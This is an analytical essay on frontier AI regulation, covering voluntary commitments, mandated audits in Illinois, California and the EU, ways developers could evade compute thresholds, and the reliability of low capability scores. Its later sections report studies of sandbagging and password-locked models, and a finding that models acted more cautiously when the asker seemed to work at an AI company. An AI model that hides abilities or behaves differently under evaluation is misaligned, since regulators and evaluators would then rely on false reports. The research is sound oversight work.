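Critics reply that a test without consequences is honest only because the developer can ignore the result and so has no need to rig it. If the developer releases a dangerous model anyway, an accurate warning leaves the public no safer than a false reassurance would. Alfour makes a similar complaint.

A written commitment does not fully solve this problem, because the company that wrote it can change it. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's 2026 revision abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky had suggested from the start that voluntary commitments could include an escape clause for when a less careful rival is close to building a more capable model. Painter would require a developer that invokes such a clause to tell the authorities, its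 staff and the public that it is no longer managing the risk adequately. That would make it harder to abandon a commitment quietly, but the developer would still go ahead with the model.

Supporters answer that voluntary testing is a step toward law. Karnofsky's 2024 timetable gave companies one to two years to publish commitments and learn which tests and safeguards were practical. Industry standards and outside audits would follow, and regulation might come about two years after the start. In a later essay, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, he argued that releasing imperfect risk policies early and improving them may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough.

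Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, give a related reason not to fix the details too soon. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues would start with broad legal duties and add more specific rules as practice matures. They assume that companies' incentives differ from the public interest, so they want regulators and third parties to watch closely how companies comply in the meantime.

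This has partly happened. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with published policies. Anthropic says the principles behind these policies helped inform the laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, also describes the company frameworks as a foundation for regulation. However, the American laws contain no tripwire like Karnofsky's, with a capability and a safeguard written into the statute.

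To write such a rule, legislators would need to know which test results count as crossing the line. The AI Security Institute hopes eventually to attach a set of evaluations to each capability threshold and define those results in advance, which would leave developers less room to reinterpret a bad score. Even then, Goodhart's law is a reason for caution. A quick quiz may predict laboratory performance well while developers have no stake in the score, but stop doing so once release depends on a low score. Methods from voluntary tests therefore need to be tried against a developer that is trying to beat them before a law relies on them.

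Karnofsky does not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he thinks the law should ultimately be stricter than anything developers would choose for themselves. He also concedes that if-then commitments may not be ready to contain extremely dangerous capabilities if those arrive within a few years.

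## The case for audits required by law

A law can require outside audits without specifying the tests. The legislature decides which developers must open their records to an auditor and sets the penalties for misleading one. The auditor chooses the tests and judges whether the evidence supports the developer's claims. Developers cannot refuse, as they can with a voluntary evaluation, and legislators do not have to guess which test results will matter in two years. Supporters accept that high stakes give developers a reason to distort results, and they want audits to make distortion easier to catch.

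Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that if only careful companies volunteer for audits, those companies bear a cost their competitors avoid, while the public stays exposed to the unaudited companies. As a first step, they recommend that governments demand audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence. They treat a general mandate as a hedge in case market pressure proves too weak. The paper has nearly 50 authors, who do not all endorse every claim. Several work for organisations that test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain work from a mandate.

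### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a review in which outsiders use a company's non-public information to check its safety and security claims and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. They want audits to look beyond the model mainly because of the risk of an "abstraction error", in which a correct finding about one part of a company gives a false picture of the whole.

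A developer may run a public chatbot with strong controls alongside an internal research model with much broader permissions, and an audit of the chatbot alone would miss the greater danger. A model also becomes more dangerous if the developer adds a tool or loosens a filter after the test. A model that refuses a harmful request in an ordinary chat may still help with it when software breaks the work into small steps. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards that the auditor checked.

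These errors can be accidental, but a developer could also cause them on purpose by pointing the auditor to its best-behaved system. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors examine a company's models, computing hardware and governance together. Records of chip use can reveal a training run that the company did not mention. Interviews and decision logs can show who approved a release and what incentives they faced.

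### What checking a claim adds

Outsiders who see only a low score cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the developer hardly looked for it. An auditor inside the company can start by checking whether the developer did what it said it did, which is easier to determine.

An auditor can check whether a developer tested a restricted version of a model and released a stronger one by comparing statistical signatures of the tested model and the model customers use. If the developer ran a test with and without tools and published only the lower score, its logs should contain both runs. Auditors can also repeat a sample of the developer's own evaluations. To stop a developer from training a model on the auditor's questions, Brundage and colleagues would have the developer promise not to look at the questions, and would plant marker data among them that could later expose a breach. If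 a company withheld information without good reason, the auditor would draw an adverse conclusion, as auditors do in other industries.

Audits do not remove the limit that Barnett and Thiergart described. Even when an auditor confirms that a developer tested its model carefully and honestly, the model may have an ability that nobody found. Audits help most against a developer that knows more than it reported, or could easily have learned more.

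How much they help depends on how deep they go. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers of an audit how far they can rely on it:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any intentional concealment |
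| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of favourable results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several colluding parties |
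| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. But auditors at AAL-1 take the company's word for most things, so audits at that level would not catch a developer that lied. Audits start to protect against selective reporting at AAL-2, and against most deliberate concealment only at AAL-3. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of that year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

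Cost should not be the main obstacle to required audits. An AAL-1 audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year, though these estimates have "very high uncertainty". An audit costing $5 million a year would take 1% of the revenue of the smallest company that Illinois's audit rule covers.

### Illinois requires an audit

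Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires an independent audit. Its Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and its House by 110 to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

The developer picks the auditor. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the two cannot have any financial tie apart from the audit fee, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The unredacted versions should expose a developer that used redactions to hide a bad result. But a right to materials may not include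 a right to interview staff, and auditors often learn from interviews whether people follow a written policy.

Lawyers disagree about what the audit covers. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute as requiring an audit of compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit the same way. Levi and colleagues describe an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations, plus an assessment of the developer's internal controls. The broader reading would let the auditor check incident reports and public risk summaries as well as the framework. The narrower reading has better support because DLA Piper quotes the statute directly.

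On either reading, the auditor checks the developer against rules that the developer largely wrote. Akerman, another law firm, compares the Act to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves buyers to judge it. According to the software distributor Carahsoft, the auditor must report on compliance and make recommendations. Carahsoft also says the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The official summary of the bill lists no power to halt a model after a bad audit.

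The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, Davis Wright Tremaine reports. These penalties are small compared with the value of a release. In the earlier example, a blocked release would cost the developer $100 million and distorting the test would cost $1 million. With a single penalty of $3 million, distortion pays unless the chance of discovery exceeds about 96%. This figure assumes the auditor discovers the distortion in time to block the release. An annual audit may come months after the release, when the developer has already made its sales. Distortion would then cost about $4 million in all, even if discovery were certain, plus any damage from lawsuits or lost customers.

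A weaker federal rule could also displace Illinois's audit requirement. Illinois lets developers comply with a designated federal standard instead of its own, but only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. California and New York have similar exemptions without the audit condition. Illinois's condition would not prevent Congress from overriding the state's law.

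### California regulates the auditors

On 9 September 2026 California's Governor Newsom approved two laws that set standards for AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. The first law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, explicitly disclaims any such duty. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether applicants have technical expertise and stay independent of the companies they assess. It must also develop procedures for suspending or removing designated organizations, taking into account problems such as misrepresentation and conflicts of interest. Working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies will advise the agency, which gives the industry a say in the standards auditors will apply.

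An earlier, more ambitious version of the bill included a new state commission and assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to a July analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law has neither, and it defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of auditors and, from 1 January 2029, bars anyone not on it from selling or conducting a covered audit. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not review their own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the developer for the subject of the audit. They must also list any material gaps in the access they received, which makes it harder for a developer to restrict an audit and then present it as complete.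 But the auditor delivers the report to the developer, and the Act requires neither to publish it. Earlier drafts would have barred auditors from joining the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final text bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in it.

In California, the developer chooses whether to have an audit, whom to hire and what to show the auditor. A bad finding brings no automatic penalty. Other states may go further. A New York State Senate (2026) bill from May would add third-party verification to the RAISE Act. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

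### Europe asks for outside evaluations

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, which comes closer to testing the model itself than the Illinois audit does. The developer appoints the evaluators and should give them adequate access, time and information. It then considers their findings when deciding for itself whether the risk is acceptable.

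The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The developer can also skip it if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough but failed to appoint any. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could argue that its new model closely resembles the old one, or set terms that few evaluators would accept. The AI Office would have to examine the comparison or the search to detect either tactic.

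### Whether the audits would be any good

An audit can turn into a checklist, as Brundage and colleagues themselves warn. They say that a narrow scope lets a company meet its commitments in form but not in substance. They would let auditors set their own measures of success and widen the inquiry when they find a problem. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for company accounts after the Enron scandal. That body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access to see whether the conclusions matched. These safeguards address the problem well in their proposal, but the Illinois law still lets a developer write an undemanding framework and pass. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the auditor's task as deciding whether the developer has "substantially complied",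 which makes passing easier still.

There may also be too few people to do the work. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column in CPA Practice Advisor, criticises the state for requiring auditors to be competent without having a licence, registry or disciplinary board for them. It calls AI auditing "a profession that does not exist". In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the journalist Krywko interviews Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that many such experts own shares in the companies they would audit. Auditors may also turn down the riskiest models for fear of lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, combining specialists from several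 firms and giving auditors limited legal protection. Only a handful of companies meet the Illinois thresholds, so the shortage is less alarming than it sounds. California's registry may eventually help, but it opens a year after the Illinois audits begin.

Audit methods are harder to fix than staffing. Krywko reports an August 2026 study by the non-profit lab Transluce, which gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. Models answered somewhat more cautiously when the person appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, and newer models' reasoning no longer does. An auditor's test could therefore mislead even if the developer were honest. However, much of an audit does not depend on the model's behaviour. An auditor can still establish which version the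 developer released, which results it left out and who approved the decision.

The last worry is that a developer will use an approved audit as a defence after its model causes harm. Some people have proposed legal protection for developers that submit to audits, but Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would make things worse, because companies would get "something for nothing". California's SB 813 offers less protection, making an audit that follows a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can still put a favourable report before a court, and a weak audit may persuade a jury that does not know how little the auditor saw. The list of limitations that AB 1405 requires would help a claimant to challenge the report.

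## Whether a legal limit can be evaded

Supporters of legal limits expect them to be harder to game than tests, because an official applying a compute threshold only has to compare two numbers, while an auditor has to judge how hard a developer looked for a danger. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is the best one to examine, because the European Commission has published detailed rules for counting. Those rules stop developers from using the simplest trick, splitting one training run into two, but other tricks remain possible.

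### Counting the operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb for dense transformers, language models in which every parameter helps to process every piece of text:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*C* is the number of training operations, *P* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model trains on. For each token, running it through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how the parameters should change takes about four more.

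A developer that trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens uses 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (8 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 12 trillion tokens, the total is 1.44 × 10²⁵, above the threshold, so the law presumes the model poses systemic risk.

The developer has to cut a third of its training data to get from the larger run to the smaller one. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, use a scaling law under which that cut would raise the model's test loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by roughly 6%. To game the limit, the developer has to recover the lost ability without adding compute that counts toward the limit.

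A developer can also understate how much computation it used. The European Commission accepts any estimation method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. One approved method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reached. For 10,000 Nvidia H100s running for 25 days, this gives 8.5 × 10²⁴ operations if they averaged 40% of peak speed and 1.07 × 10²⁵ if they averaged 50%. A developer that was unsure of the average could pick the lower figure to stay under the 10²⁵ threshold, although it must document its assumptions. This only helps if the run is close to the threshold, because no plausible average would bring a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations under it.

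A developer could also report a false figure, which is plainly illegal but, for now, hard to detect from outside. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU relies on figures that developers report themselves and has no independent technical means of checking them. Cloud companies' billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but they do not cover a developer's own data centres. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against a customer trying to disguise the work. Meters built into chips would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

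### Routes around the threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos examine techniques that preserve or improve a model's abilities while using less training compute. They wrote before the Commission issued its guidelines, and much of their analysis of US rules concerns the revoked executive order. The table compares their estimates and proposals with the EU's current rules.

| Route | Training compute it could save | What the EU counts | Fix proposed by Pistillo and Villalobos |
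|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) | None, but it divides the total into stages | All of the developer's own training; another company normally becomes responsible only above a third of the original compute | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Expansion (adding new parameters to a trained model) | 20% to 76% | Training of the old and new parts together | A lower threshold for expanded models, between 2 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ in the EU |
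| Distillation (training a small model on a large one's outputs) | Up to about 90% | The small model's training and the generation of private training data, but not the large model's training | Cover the small model if the large one is above the threshold, or use a threshold ten times lower |
| More computation per answer | About 99%, and more in maths and coding | Nothing | Add the excess to the training total |

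### Further training and the one-third rule

Suppose the developer in the example stops at 8 trillion tokens, declares the model finished, and then "fine-tunes" it on another 4 trillion tokens of general text. The American executive order did not specify whether the second stage counted toward its threshold. California's vetoed SB 1047 would apparently have counted it only if the original model was already above 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could have ended the first stage just below that threshold and continued training in the second.

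This doesn't work in the EU, because the European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. The extra 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations therefore count toward the model's total, bringing it to 1.44 × 10²⁵. The developer must keep track of the total after release and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold.

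The rules are looser when a different company does the further training. That company normally becomes the model's legal provider, with a provider's duties, only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original took 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, a third is 3.2 × 10²⁴. A second company could therefore add 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations without normally becoming the provider. This would bring the model's total training to 1.27 × 10²⁵ operations, even though the first company stopped below 10²⁵. A third company could then do the same. At the rate of about $100 million for 10²⁶ operations that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the second company's training would cost only about $3 million.

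This gap is narrower than it looks from the arithmetic. The one-third figure is an indicative criterion for whether a modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could still act on a smaller change that had a large effect. The rule also excludes anyone acting on the original developer's behalf, so the developer cannot use the gap by hiring a contractor to finish the model. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original compute must instead use a third of 10²⁵ if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it does not. The Commission says that few modifications currently reach the one-third mark and that it wrote the rule mainly for the future.

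Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% rule would cover the second company in this example, if the EU adopted it for outside modifiers. They derive the figure from the smallest improvement that is unlikely to be chance. In data from the paper on Chinchilla, a language model, test loss varies by about 1%, so they look for a 2% improvement. Under the same scaling law, that takes about 14.4% more compute (0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144). Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, so the rule would exempt the tens of thousands of people who adapt published models.

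This rule is weak because test loss measures general ability, while a dangerous ability may be narrow. Pistillo and Villalobos note that fine-tuning has its largest effects on narrow tasks, and that one method drastically improved performance using 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. A company could train a model heavily on virology and stay far below 15%. The same objection applies to the Commission's one-third figure.

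Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of the compute count. They argue that it usually uses too little compute to matter, that people repeat it too often for anyone to measure it, and that the research linking compute to ability is about the main training run. Their advice depends on the main run remaining the chief source of new ability. Caputo (2025) sees increasing evidence that the main run is losing that role, with serious consequences for rules that assume it will keep it. If more of a model's ability comes from later stages, the EU's cumulative count will work better than one that stops at the main run.

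Cumulative counting also solves part of the expansion problem. A developer cannot train a small model, add untrained parameters and count only the second stage, because the Commission also counts the compute used to train any reused weights. But expansion can reduce the total compute needed. In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos reproduce, expanded models needed about half the compute to match models trained from scratch. At that rate, the 12-trillion-token model in the example would need about 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations and would fall under the threshold even if the developer counted all the compute. A lower threshold for expanded models would cover it, but the savings vary so much between methods that any single threshold would be wrong for most of them.

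### Distillation

Distillation exploits the most serious gap in the EU's rules. The developer first trains a large "teacher" model, then uses its outputs to train a smaller "student". The European Commission counts toward the student's total the compute used to generate private training data with the teacher, including data the developer discards, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

For example, training a teacher with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations. Generating 2 trillion tokens for the student takes about 4 × 10²⁴ more, because producing text takes about a third as many operations per token as training on it. Training a 200-billion-parameter student on that text then takes 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The student's official total leaves out the teacher's training, so it is only 6.4 × 10²⁴, comfortably below the threshold. In all, the student depends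 on nearly 10²⁶ operations. If the developer had generated ten times as much text and kept the best tenth, the Commission would have counted the operations for generating all of it, and the total would have been over 4 × 10²⁵.

If the developer also sells the teacher model, the full duties apply to the teacher but may not apply to the student. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a bolder version, in which the developer sells only the student and never releases the teacher. They say its success would depend on how thoroughly regulators verify compute reports and whether regulators look for unreleased models.

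The Commission could reply in two ways. Under its guidelines, a model counts as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, and writing a commercial model's training data might qualify. The guidelines also list distillation among the techniques that make the boundary between models unclear, and they treat a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model. On that reading, a student distilled from the developer's own teacher would have the same status as the teacher. But this is hard to reconcile with the explicit exclusion of the teacher's training compute. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

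It is less certain how much ability a distilled model keeps than how much compute distillation saves. Pistillo and Villalobos base their tenfold figure partly on examples such as Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT and took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, but a model trained with a tenth of the compute can be less capable. They also cite results in which distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. Even that smaller saving would reduce a run of 1.44 × 10²⁵ operations to 5.8 × 10²⁴.

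Pistillo and Villalobos proposed two fixes. Covering every model distilled from a teacher model above the threshold would be harder to evade, but it would also cover a tiny model that runs on a phone and poses no threat. The other fix, a separate threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP for distilled models, would spare the smallest ones. They thought this manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained models of that size by the end of 2024, but they warned that the number could grow quickly, since a team of six built Orca.

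*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) also favours counting the compute used to train the teacher model, and cites an earlier Commission text in support. The final guidelines do not count it. One practical difficulty is that a company that distils a rival's model through paid access may not know how much compute the rival used. A developer that trained the teacher itself would know, so the EU could count the teacher's compute in that case alone.

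### Computation at the time of use

A developer can also train a smaller model and use more compute on each request, for example by having it reason longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys existing thresholds and finds that all of them depend on training compute and none attaches a duty to inference (running a trained model).

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal computation per request can make up for about 100 times less training computation. In maths and coding, using 100,000 to a million times the normal amount can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less. They propose adding the equivalent training computation to the model's official total. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations normally uses about 10¹¹ per request. If its developer used 10¹⁴ per request, regulators would treat it as a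 model trained with 10²⁶.

This would be difficult to enforce. Training compute is fixed once training ends, but a developer can declare a low amount of computation per request and a customer can then raise it. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can run the model as many times as they can afford. Pistillo and Villalobos also doubt that many developers would take this route, because it makes every answer more expensive. A company serving millions of customers would rarely accept a thousandfold increase in cost, but a criminal who needs one working attack might. The uncounted inference therefore matters more for what users can do with a small model than as a way for its developer to avoid regulation. A capability test that allows many attempts could detect this danger, which a count of training operations would miss.

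### When the number is only a presumption

The European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as one with systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Any of the routes above could therefore get a model under the threshold without preventing its designation. However, someone has to notice the model and show what it can do, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

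A developer whose model crosses the threshold can also try to rebut the presumption by submitting evidence, including benchmark results, that the model is not as capable as the most advanced models. The developer bears the burden of proof, must keep meeting its duties while the Commission decides, and cannot rely on safeguards to show that the model carries no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end unless the facts change or the evidence turns out to be misleading.

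This gives the developer a reason to want low scores, even though the rule looks purely numerical. It can pick the tests that make its model look ordinary, which Yew and colleagues call "benchmark shopping", or it can sandbag. The standard of comparison also rises as the best models improve, so the same scores become better evidence for an exemption each year. The EU lets officials consider more than the number, which makes its threshold harder to evade by staying below it, but the same flexibility brings back the problems of testing for models above it.

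### Avoision and its precedents

Compute is only one target. Yew and colleagues divide possible avoision of the AI Act into three tiers, according to the part of the law a company tries to exploit:

- **Scope.** The company arranges its business so that the Act does not apply. It might run an AI system outside Europe and pass the output to a person there, who makes the decision that affects Europeans. The company could then argue that nobody used the AI's output in the EU.
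- **Exemptions.** The company claims an exception meant for someone else. It might present commercial work as scientific research, then look away as the results find their way into products.
- **Categories.** The company accepts that the Act applies but aims for a class with lighter duties. It might distil a model to get below 10²⁵ operations, or spread training over so many devices that it can claim not to know the total.

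The month after Yew and colleagues presented their paper, the Commission published guidelines that weaken the last excuse by requiring developers to estimate their compute before the main training run begins.

Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the Act, which was still new, and they argue mostly from precedent. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. Chrysler designed a car to count as a light truck under American environmental rules, imported it as a passenger car to avoid a tax on trucks, then removed the rear seats so that it counted as a truck again. In a closer parallel, chipmakers redesigned processors to fit under American export limits. These cases show that companies will exploit a definition when they profit from it, but not how often AI developers will do so.

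It is unclear whether evading the Act's threshold is worthwhile for developers. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, a training run at the European threshold of 10²⁵ costs roughly $10 million, and compliance would add little to that. A developer is therefore more likely to redesign a model to avoid delay or scrutiny than to save money. Yew and colleagues also caution that courts have yet to interpret the Act and may reject some of these strategies.

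### Losing ground without gaming

A fixed compute threshold becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve, even if every developer is honest. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly saving in compute. At that rate, a developer could match the 1.44 × 10²⁵-operation model with less than 10²⁵ operations after about four months. Matching a model that took 10²⁵ operations in August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force, would have taken about 1.1 × 10²⁴ by August 2026. That saving from ordinary progress is about as large as Pistillo and Villalobos's highest general estimate for distillation.

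*The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions that a training threshold must meet to restrain dangerous AI: advanced models must require large, monitored groups of chips, and models below the threshold must remain harmless. Better algorithms undermine the second condition, and distributed training, which spreads one run across many sites, undermines the first. For example, Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would leave 16-chip groups undeclared. Twenty such groups working together at full speed would reach 10²⁵ operations in a year, ten times the agreement's cap. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of undeclared groups, reducing their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, but warns that a skilled adversary might avoid detection.

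Experts disagree about whether to raise or lower the compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would cut the European threshold tenfold for distilled models. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, would raise it tenfold for all models and review it periodically. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler, so a fixed threshold soon covers models that are no longer exceptional. Raising it, however, exempts more capable models.

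An early draft of SB 1047 covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This rule would have remained effective as algorithms improved, and it would have covered distilled models. But the draft relied on common benchmarks to judge performance, so a developer could have benefited from a low score. The final version of the bill dropped the rule.

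### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Such a law could apply to any company whose spending on AI research passes a set amount. Its duties would extend to the company's work as a whole, including unreleased models.

A legal trigger based on research spending would close most of the routes described above. A company that distils a small model still pays to train the teacher, and splitting a training run leaves the total cost unchanged. A company that finds a more efficient algorithm would still be covered unless it also spent less. The trigger would also cover a laboratory that spends billions on research but has no sales, which the revenue test in the American state laws would miss.

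Companies would have other ways to stay under the limit. They could divide research between affiliates, record it as product development or leave it to a partner. Regulators have more experience with these tactics than with distillation, because tax and accounting rules already define which companies count as one group and what counts as research. Many companies also have a reason to report high research spending to tax authorities, since it can earn them tax relief, and a regulator could compare those figures with the ones reported under the limit. The law would still need precise definitions. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* warns that badly drawn exclusions let developers leave large parts of their work uncounted.

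The bigger problem with a spending rule is that it would miss some dangerous models. A small company that distils a dangerous model from a published one may spend very little, so Pistillo and Villalobos's warning about cheap techniques fully applies. A compute threshold might miss that company too, but the EU could still designate its model. A spending rule would also cover large companies whose research poses little danger. Like a compute threshold, it works better for choosing which developers to supervise than for deciding which models need safeguards.

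## Whether a low capability score can be trusted

A low score can spare a developer costly safeguards under its own framework and help it rebut the European presumption of systemic risk. But the score is good evidence only if the evaluator can tell a weak model from one that somebody has barely tested or has made to look weak. Experiments since 2024 suggest that evaluators who can train a model further will often recover a hidden ability, but are much worse at showing that anybody hid it.

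### Too few attempts

A developer can get a low score, without deceiving anyone, by allowing the model too few attempts. A model that solves a hacking task 5% of the time has about a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰). But if an evaluator gives the model one attempt at each of ten such tasks, there is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that it will fail them all, and the developer could truthfully report a score of zero.

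Ruling out a rare success takes many attempts. To exclude a 5% success rate with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs 59 failures in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Excluding a 1% success rate takes 299. Running that many attempts costs little for a short question but a lot for an attack that takes an AI agent several hours, so a developer can often cite cost as the reason for running too few.

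This arithmetic holds only if the attempts are independent. A model that lacks a vital fact may fail its twentieth attempt for the same reason as its first. An average of 5% could also mean that a model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, so further attempts would not solve any more tasks. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by repeating each task and reporting results for each one.

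The attacker must also be able to tell which attempt succeeded. A hacker can quickly see whether an exploit works, while a novice with 20 versions of a biological protocol may need weeks in a laboratory to find the right one. Repeated attempts therefore matter more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

Poor tools can hide as much capability as too few attempts, as the jump from 5% to 71% in Google's Project Naptime showed. The wording of a prompt can matter too. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. An evaluator who writes like an amateur could accidentally lower the score, and a real attacker could get better answers by sounding like an expert.

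### Results before and after safeguards

Refusals can hide a model's abilities, so *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should publish results from before and after they add safeguards. The first set of results estimates what someone could do after stealing the model's weights or getting round its refusals. The second shows how well the safeguards work against people who use the model as sold.

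Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the finished models almost never refused. The answers gave a minimum estimate of each model's knowledge. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe.

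| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

OpenAI's o1 refused about as often as Gemini but scored far higher on the chemistry questions. If an evaluator had used only the open-ended requests and counted refusals as wrong, o1 could not have scored above about 15%, even if all its answers were correct. Bowen and colleagues present the numbers as an illustration, and answering chemistry questions is very different from making a weapon.

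Few companies at the time published results for their models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude but did not say how often it still refused, and did not report results for the finished model. Meta described some cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests, so a result labelled as coming from an unrestricted model can still understate the model's ability.

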